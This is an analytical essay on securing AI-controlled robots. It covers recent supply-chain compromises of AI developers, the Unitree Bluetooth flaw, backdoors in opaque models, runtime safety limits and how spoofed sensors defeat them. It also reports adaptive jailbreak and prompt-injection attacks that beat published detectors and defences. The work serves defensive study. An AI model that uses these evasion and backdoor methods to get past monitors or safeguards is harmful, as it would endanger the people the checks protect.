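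AWS found that the malicious code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, not because of any AWS safeguard. It said that no customers lost data. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the attacker meant the code as a warning about Amazon's security. Amazon publicly acknowledged the problem almost a week after the code became available.

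The compromise of Nx a month later did more harm. Nx is a tool that turns source code into finished software, and it was downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On 21 August its maintainers added an automatic check on the titles of proposed code changes. The check inserted each title into a command without making it safe, so anyone could run a command by writing it into a title. The maintainers soon removed the check from the main version, but copies remained in older versions, and the attacker apparently used one of these, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

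Socket, a software security company, explained that the attacker used this access to steal the team's tokens for publishing Nx. The malicious versions searched programmers' computers for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, partly by using AI coding tools already installed there, and posted what they found on public pages. Some versions stayed available for about four hours and others for nearly twelve, based on times in the maintainers' advisory, which CIRCL reproduces.

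Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* follows one victim from the first infection to the damage:

1. An employee opened a code editor, and its Nx plug-in updated itself and ran the malware.
2. The malware stole the employee's token for GitHub, the site where the company kept its code.
3. The attackers used the token to find the credentials of an automated account in the company's build system.
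4. The company's Amazon cloud trusted that build system, so the attackers could enter and create an administrator role for themselves.
5. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public.

The attackers went from a stolen token to full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. Google Cloud does not name the company or describe it as an AI developer. But a robot maker that kept its models and updates in such an account would have lost control of them too.

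### Attacks on AI developers in 2026

The attacks of 2026 reached AI companies more directly. In March a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use language models from many companies. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*.

Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* traces TeamPCP's campaign to a misconfigured GitHub process at Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities. The attackers stole a token, used it to put malicious code into 76 of 77 versions of Trivy's GitHub add-on, and collected secrets from organisations that ran the add-on automatically. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, using credentials that reportedly came from LiteLLM's build system. The malicious code in the second ran whenever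 any Python program started on the computer, even one that did not use LiteLLM. It collected passwords and encryption keys and installed a backdoor.

In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked the breach to more than 2,500 organisations and a large leak of their data.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that its developers had accidentally published a master key in May and deleted the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used it to take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code, then released a version that stole credentials. PyPI offered this version for only about two hours, but Wiz, a cloud security company, counted some 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be lower, because one organisation's automated systems can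 download a package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could reach.

In May 2026, TeamPCP compromised TanStack, a set of packages for building websites, and OpenAI was among the victims. The malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). OpenAI found no theft of user data and no unauthorized change to its production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates. TeamPCP separately threatened to leak about five gigabytes of source code from Mistral AI, a French developer.

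The thieves seem to have wanted credentials and money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes criminals who resell stolen access to AI models. Some companies ran up millions of dollars in charges before they noticed, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so readers should treat Unit 42's figures with some caution.

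These accounts are good evidence that attackers can reach AI developers' computers, often and in large numbers. But none describes attackers altering model weights or making a machine move, so concluding that the same attackers could or would take over a robot requires a further inference.

### The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an ordinary flaw, which they called UniPwn, that could give an attacker control of robots made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. It affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

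Owners use Bluetooth to send a new robot the name and password of their Wi-Fi network. Unitree encrypted these messages with the same keys on different robots, and the researchers had found the keys. To pass the identity check, an attacker only had to send the word "unitree" encrypted with those keys. The robot then inserted the network name or password into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could send a command in place of the name and the robot would run it with full administrator rights.

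The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Administrator rights would let an attacker do much more, such as installing software or blocking updates. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. They did not report that anyone had used the flaw to cause an injury. The attack did not involve an AI model and would also have worked on a robot controlled entirely by hand-written rules.

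Makris and Finisterre told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that they first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

### Does opacity make intrusion worse?

An engineer who checks a forklift's settings can see that someone has changed a threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, but altered weights in an opaque model are much harder to notice. Comparing the weights with an earlier version does not help much if the developer has retrained the model since, because retraining can change nearly all of them. Opacity therefore matters even if ordinary intrusion is the larger danger, because it can hide what an intruder did.

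The damage can also be selective. Smith and Ingram cite work by Zehavi and colleagues, who made simple changes to the weights of face recognition models so that the models failed only on particular people. A company that tested such a model on other people would find nothing wrong.

More testing does not solve this, because there are too many possible triggers to try. Suppose that an intruder makes the forklift's model miss a worker whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. The pattern is a square of four by four pixels, each black or white, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square can go in 221 × 221 = 48,841 places. A tester trying every pattern in every place would need about 3.2 billion altered copies of a single photograph. Real triggers can also be larger, use colour or consist of an ordinary object.

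The National Academies committee accepted that nobody can test for every possible trigger. It recommended making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the model's performance while the machine runs. Monitoring may help when a backdoor makes the model worse over time, but if the backdoor causes a single collision, the warning comes too late. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors are a harder problem, because no efficient test finds them.

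### Signatures and provenance records

A defender can tell whether someone has changed a model's weights without understanding them. A program can calculate a file's hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. With SHA-256, a widely used type of hash, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before it loads the model. Smith and Ingram recommend such checks for any model that comes from outside.

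A provenance record adds a signed history of the file, which can include entries showing which source code and data went into the model and which computer system built it. An investigator can use it to trace where a suspicious version came from, and an operator can refuse a model that did not come from the expected place. Both measures work equally well on opaque and readable models. They are a good defense against an intruder who replaces a model on a download site or on the robot itself.

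A matching hash proves only that a file is the one somebody approved. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of Amazon Q's malicious version so that customers could identify it. The attacker's code had gone out through Amazon's release process, so a customer who checked only that the extension came from Amazon would have accepted it.

Intruders can also steal the credentials used to approve software. OpenAI replaced its certificates in case someone used them to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the intruders in the October attack on LiteLLM used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve their malicious releases.

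After its own compromise, the Nx team stopped using stored publishing tokens, which an intruder could steal and use later. It now uses trusted publishing, in which the package index accepts a release from an approved build system that gets a temporary credential each time. But TanStack's attackers got around temporary credentials without compromising any maintainer's password. They tampered with a cache, a store of files that the build system reuses, and used the build system itself to steal its publishing token as soon as the token was created. A provenance record for a package published this way could correctly name TanStack's build system without revealing the malware.

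The file a robot runs may also not be the one the developer first signed. Developers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and the original signature then no longer matches. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers prepared models whose planted behaviour appeared only after compression. The developer therefore has to test and sign the compressed version as well.

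A valid signature also doesn't rule out weaknesses that were there when the developer signed the model. A sticker on a road sign can cause a signed model to misread the sign as easily as an unsigned one. A dishonest supplier can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor. Even a complete and accurate list of the training data may not help, because the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would look like ordinary web pages on it.

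## The view that independent limits can contain an unpredictable model

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce safeguards that override an unsafe controller. Auto GCAS had to calculate where the aircraft was heading, where the ground was and how an F-16 could climb away, but it needed no information about why the pilot was flying at the ground.

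An opaque model can take the pilot's place as the main controller. Because the safeguard does not depend on how the main controller works, engineers can try to prove that the machine stays within its limits whatever the controller commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. Without such a proof, a robot maker that retrains its model every month would have to test each new version from scratch.

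An independent limit is also the best available defence against a hidden backdoor. A supplier who plants the kind of undetectable backdoor Goldwasser described can choose the model's output, but the machine will still make only the movements the limit allows. The same is true if an attacker uses a sticker, a poisoned dataset or a stolen password, as long as the attacker cannot also gain access to the limit.

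The proof applies to a mathematical description of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real machine behaves very differently, as a truck with worn brakes might. They also think some confidence in the main controller is necessary even with a limit. Somebody has to check the limit itself, so many engineers want it to be as simple as possible.

### A safety controller with its own sensors

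A safety controller is a separate industrial controller that stops a process when measurements leave a safe range. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a Unitree G1 humanoid at Siemens. The robot moved small cubes in an area of about 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor closing off most of the edge. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, covered the open side. When anything broke a beam, the safety controller sent the robot a stop command, and the robot could not move again until someone reset the system. The robot's own software had no part in detecting the intrusion.

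The robot could also stop when its onboard laser sensor detected an obstacle. Ding and colleagues left this function out of their safety case because nobody had established that it worked independently.

Engineers can estimate how often such equipment will fail. Ding's team cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the detection and decision parts together have about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, or roughly one every 19,000 years of operation. That figure comes from data on component failures, so it does not cover deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment.

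### Simplex

A safety controller of this kind usually stops the machine, but the Simplex architecture keeps a second controller ready to take over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

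The monitor must act before the machine breaks a rule, because by then it may be too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore checks whether the machine is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the condition is:

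v² ≤ 2ad

Suppose a forklift is 2 metres from a wall, moving at 2.6 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1.69 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. The model commands the same speed for another half second. That would leave the truck 0.7 metres from the wall, where it could stop only from 1.67 m/s or less. If the monitor checks twice a second, it has to reject the command now and let the simple controller brake.

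*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls this switching rule the key challenge in designing a Simplex system. The rule has to switch early enough to be useful, but not so early that it keeps interrupting a model that is working properly. The paper's monitor calculates every position the vehicle could reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle.

The simple controller may itself be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to replace advance verification with checks while the system runs, so engineers don't need to know how either controller works internally. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

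### Barrier conditions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other, which can wear out motors and throw passengers around. A barrier condition instead trims the model's command by as little as possible. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x (its position, speed and so on) that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. They then require:

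h(x) ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, the machine may use up its margin quickly. The permitted rate falls as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. Even if the machine always uses up its margin as fast as the condition allows, the margin after time t is h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

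If h is the distance in metres to a line the robot must not cross, and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach the line at up to 2 m/s from a metre away, 1 m/s from half a metre and 0.2 m/s from ten centimetres. If the model outputs a command to approach at 1.5 m/s from half a metre, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s. The filter does not limit movement parallel to the line, because that does not bring the robot closer to it.

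This simple version assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the condition requires, which at one metre is 4 m/s². The forklift above can brake at only half that rate, so for a machine like it, h has to include the stopping distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) does this by predicting the smallest gap between arm and person during a worst-case stop, then subtracting a minimum distance of 25 centimetres. If no command satisfies the condition, the paper's main controller brakes as hard as the motors allow.

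### When a robot arm must start to stop

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed Parma and colleagues assume for their standard controller. The arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows evenly to a stop over 0.3 seconds.

| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
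| Arm, before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm, while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| **Total** | | **0.89 m** |

The arm must begin stopping when the person is 0.89 metres away, before any margins are added. Engineers add one margin for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and others for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used margins of 8, 2 and 2 centimetres in its experiments, which would make the total here 1.01 metres. Speed matters more than the margins, since an arm moving at 2.0 m/s with the same brakes would need 1.92 metres.

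For this calculation, the engineer has to know how fast the arm can move and brake, but not what commands the model might send it.

However, the sum depends on an accurate distance reading. If an attacker makes the sensor overstate the person's distance by half a metre, the arm will start to stop when the real gap is 0.39 metres. It will reach the person about 0.15 seconds later, still moving at 0.83 m/s. If the attacker hides the person from the sensor, the arm will not brake.

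This method of calculating the separation distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the current standard for robot cells. The separation distance now has its own normative annex, which a company must follow if it claims to meet the standard. The method above is still current in outline, but a real installation needs the annex's full calculation. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the revision is partly a response to the spread of networked robots.

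The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not establish a safe distance between a household robot and a small child.

### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and production lines. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work.

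Their four principles tell operators to understand AI, to consider whether it suits the job, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and fail-safe practices. (The introduction gives the fourth principle a slightly different title, which refers to safety and security practices.)

CISA and ASD's ACSC list poor explainability as an AI risk that can affect physical safety, lengthen recovery times and make troubleshooting harder. This complicates the claim that nobody needs to understand the model. A limit can stop a pump before it bursts a pipe, but the plant's staff still have to decide whether it is safe to switch the model back on. The agencies suggest trying tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

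They also want operators to demand that vendors explain which AI features a product contains, list its software components and say where the models run. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, set rules on how the vendor uses their data, and keep the ability to turn off AI features.

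If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they make that switch, and to plan how staff will bypass or replace it. They also recommend limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

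The document's recommendations are voluntary. They show that security agencies in several countries favour independent limits, but the document reports no tests of those limits. Later sections cover better evidence on whether limits hold, from experiments on robots run by language models and from incidents in plants and buildings.

### Deceived sensors

A limit can enforce its rule perfectly and still fail if its sensor data are wrong. In the forklift example, moving the emergency stop from a laser scanner to the camera model made injury 48 times more likely. A limit that seems independent can have the same weakness. Parma's barrier filter was separate from the robot's task, but it located the person using a stereo camera and software that finds 18 points on the human body. Such software usually relies on a trained neural network, so an image that causes it to make an error could also defeat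 the limit.

Engineers can guard against faulty sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that reject readings outside a reasonable range, and Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. Barrier conditions can also allow for error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system can still stay within a somewhat looser version of its safe set. But a careful attacker will choose a false reading that looks reasonable, and an error of half a metre may far exceed what the engineers allowed for.

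Safety engineers also allow for faults that disable two channels at once. In one calculation that Ding's team describe, they assume that 10 per cent of dangerous failures disable both. This is a cautious figure for worn or defective parts, but if an attacker spoofs a sensor that both channels read, the figure is effectively 100 per cent.

The usual remedy is to give the limit a sensor that works on a different physical principle from the model's. A worker hidden from a camera model by a printed patch will still interrupt a light beam. Parma and colleagues added a radar sensor to check where the person was. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses.

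I think of these as good defences against an attacker who can change only what the camera sees.

Independent limits are weaker against an intruder on the network, who could falsify both readings or change the distance at which the safety controller reacts. Checksums on messages between safety devices catch accidental damage, but an intruder who can calculate a valid checksum can forge a message. The safety controller therefore needs its own sensor and credentials and, ideally, its own network.

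### Harms that are hard to measure

No simple measurement would show that a household robot was about to mix bleach with ammonia, because a sensor would first have to recognise the two liquids. Similarly, a drone choosing where to land must judge whether the ground is clear of people, which takes the kind of learned perception that an independent limit was supposed to make safe.

A rule that sounds simple can need many exceptions. Auto GCAS must keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues quote another researcher's view that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

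Engineers can often limit something measurable in place of the harm itself. No sensor detects pain, but *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how robot safety rules turn the risk of injury into a speed limit. A robot arm may touch a person while moving, as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold set for that part of the body. For the household robot, the substitute might be a locked cupboard that keeps it away from cleaning products. This would prevent the poisoning but also stop the robot from cleaning the bathroom.

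Where no substitute exists, the developer can restrict what the model is allowed to decide. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's capability from its authority. A model might be the best available tool for assessing a landing site and still not have final authority over whether to land. This restriction works only if a verified controller can take a safe action instead, such as flying back to a known site.

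### The cost of tight limits

Parma and colleagues measured how much a strict limit can reduce a robot's output. They simulated a robot arm repeating a task for 15,000 seconds beside a person, using the same recorded human movements for each controller. The arm finished 41 laps with a standard distance monitor and 994 with a barrier filter. With the filter, however, it often left its planned path to avoid the person and could have hit something else. A version of the filter that could also slow the arm down reduced the average path error by 63 per cent in simulation and by about half in a trial on a real arm.

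People may also switch off a limit that gets in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

A gentler limit can recover some of the lost work. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a warning field around the zone in which the arm must stop. If the arm stops at 0.9 metres and the warning field begins at 1.9 metres, the arm slows to half speed when a person is 1.4 metres away. Simplex can also be made less disruptive. In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes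 a version that later returns control to the neural network and retrains it to behave more safely.

These improvements can help an attacker. Returning control to the model makes sense after a chance error, but a model with a backdoor will misbehave again whenever the trigger reappears, so a system that waits for a person to reset it is safer in that case. Parma's filter is more productive partly because it uses the person's measured acceleration instead of assuming a constant walking speed, but this gives an attacker another measurement to falsify. An operator who expects deliberate attacks may have to accept a cruder and slower limit than one who worries only about accidents.

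### When stopping is dangerous

A safety controller can make most factory machines safe by cutting their power, but a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume that a machine with no power is harmless. Their safety controller commands the robot to stand still and keep its balance instead of cutting its power.

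The limit therefore works only if the robot responds correctly to the stop message. Ding's team could use established methods to assess the light curtain and the safety controller, but not the robot's response, because that depends on Unitree's balancing software and an onboard computer without a safety rating. The team does not claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level. The G1 was also one of the models with the Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre disclosed. If an intruder took over the computer that receives the stop message, the robot could keep walking even though the light curtain and the safety controller were working correctly.

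An attacker might even use the limit to cause an accident. Anyone who can break a light beam can make the robot stop, even while it has one foot in the air and could fall.

When a machine cannot safely stop, engineers look for something else it can keep doing indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The equivalent for a humanoid robot is standing still, which requires it to keep balancing. Researchers have trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before the robot loses that ability. As Ding and colleagues point out, the network's output is a probability rather than a guarantee, and using it makes the safeguard depend on another learned model.

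## Can weaknesses be found before an attacker finds them?

A developer who found every weakness before attackers did could repair the model, or at least keep it out of machines where a failure would hurt someone. People who see the model itself as the weak point doubt that developers can find them all first. Developers can try by attacking the model themselves, proving that certain attacks cannot work, looking inside the model while it runs, or scanning it for planted backdoors.

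### The Go program that lost to bad play

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. It still had a weakness after learning from millions of games against itself, which should have exposed any simple way to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but did not need the network's gradients, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

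The program that defeated KataGo played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Good players rarely build such rings, so KataGo's training probably included few of them.

More computing time helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72 per cent of games when it ran ten million steps of search before each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

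KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that beat the repaired program in 91 per cent of games. They also tried their own repairs. After nine rounds of attacking a program and retraining it, the program resisted the earlier attackers, but a new one beat it in 81 per cent of games. A program built on a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent of its games. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

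An automated attack found a flaw in a Go-playing AI that millions of ordinary games had not exposed, which is a good argument for testing models this way. But the defenders could not remove the flaw, even though they knew what it was and could produce as many examples of it as they liked. An attacker playing Go does, however, have advantages that someone putting a sticker on a road sign lacks, such as exact control over the model's input and unlimited practice games.

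### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers of language models often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapted to each defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

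An adaptive attacker proposes an attack, observes the result, keeps what worked and tries again. The team automated this loop, often by having another language model rewrite the attacks based on their scores. It also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both |
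| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

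These figures count cases where the model wrote something it should have refused to write, or took an unauthorized action in software, such as deleting a file. None of these cases involved the movement of a physical machine. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different tasks.

Old and new results for the same defence can differ greatly. Against Meta SecAlign, a fixed list of attacks for AI assistants succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A developer who trains a model on known attacks and then tests it on similar ones learns mostly that the training worked on those attacks.

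The separate detectors failed for a different reason. Each is another trained model, so an attacker can search for text that gets past both the detector and the model behind it. Combining several detectors did not fix this. A robot maker that adds a detector to its language model therefore gets some protection, but not an independent limit like a light curtain.

On a selected group of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a success by any contestant counted. Still, a developer who relied on automated search alone would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

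Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Against the detectors, their automated search also used the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not get. They chose these conditions because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Real attackers often prefer methods that take little effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing. A detector that stops crude attempts may therefore prevent many real attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have some practical value.

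### What a proof can cover

A proof covers every attack within its stated limits, including those nobody has thought of. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a version that works on large image classifiers. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer that the model gives most often. A small change to the original image only slightly shifts the collection of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the model's answers.

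If the winning answer leads by enough, no change smaller than a radius R can overturn it:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

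To measure the size of a change, the engineer squares the change in each colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Suppose an attacker adds a 50 × 50 pixel colour sticker to the picture, changing every value under it by half the brightness range. That alters 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values, so the size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is too large for the guarantee to cover.

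The guarantee does not cover an attack that changes every value in an image by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that attack has a size of about 1.5. The proof does not rule out either attack, though either might still fail.

More noise increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. With the same voting shares, a radius of 43 would need a σ of about 19, although the image's brightness runs only from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ at 0.25, the model classified 67 per cent of the photographs correctly, and for 49 per cent the correct answer was guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1, it classified 44 per cent correctly, and for 12 per cent the correct answer was guaranteed within a radius of 3.

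Engineers also have to estimate pA and pB, because nobody can calculate them exactly for a large network. To estimate them, Cohen's team ran the model 100,000 times on each image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the resulting guarantee was wrong. A moving vehicle could not run its model that many times for every camera frame.

Other proofs deal with stickers directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes a method that masks different parts of an image and compares the model's answers. The masks are arranged so that at least one hides the whole sticker. The method guaranteed correct answers for 62.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The sticker above covers 5 per cent, so this guarantee does not apply to it. The engineer has to choose the maximum patch size in advance, and an attacker can use a larger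 one.

An engineer can use either proof to establish something useful about an opaque model without understanding how it works. But the proofs cover only the model's answers to a defined set of altered images, and they don't show what a car will do with those answers.

### CW-Net and the reasons for a car's decisions

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tried to show drivers why a car's planning model chose each manoeuvre. The researchers came from MIT and Motional, a self-driving car developer. *Nature* published a later version of their work in September 2026.

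The planning model receives a description of the road and the objects on it. It generates possible paths, scores each one for how closely it resembles human driving, and chooses the path with the highest score. CW-Net, the researchers' method, changes the last step:

1. It removes the layer that scores the paths.
2. A new layer rates each path against readable concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
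3. A second new layer calculates the score from those ratings alone.
4. A screen in the car shows the ratings as percentages.

The ratings on the screen are therefore part of the calculation that chooses the path. This is an advantage over asking a language model to explain the decision afterwards, because a plausible explanation may be unrelated to the cause. The team left the rest of the planning model unchanged, and its driving scores in simulation changed by less than 1 per cent.

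A rating that is truly part of the calculation can still misdescribe the road. In the 2024 version, CW-Net detected an average of 77 per cent of the scenes labelled with a concept, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples. Errors remained in the version that *Nature* published, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

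The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver, away from public traffic. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before the car braked, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the rating rose in much the same way.

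In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" rating on the display stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this over several runs and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Investigators later found that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planning model had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based backup had stopped the car. Because the driver saw only safe stops, the fault could easily have gone unnoticed without the display.

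*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, describes the planning model as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The cyclist case is therefore weak evidence about Motional's commercial cars, but better evidence that a backup can protect testers while hiding the model's faults from them.

The researchers also tested the explanations on people outside the car. In the 2024 version, 120 people followed reconstructions of the track events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation. Their agreement averaged 3.37 if they had seen CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 if they had seen a generic one.

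The Rundown describes two studies in the *Nature* version, one with nine Motional experts and 30 other people and another with 99 participants. In the larger study, people who saw CW-Net's explanations predicted the car's behaviour better than those who saw information about speed and steering, including during surprising events. The team made the public-road recordings for that study while a human was driving the car.

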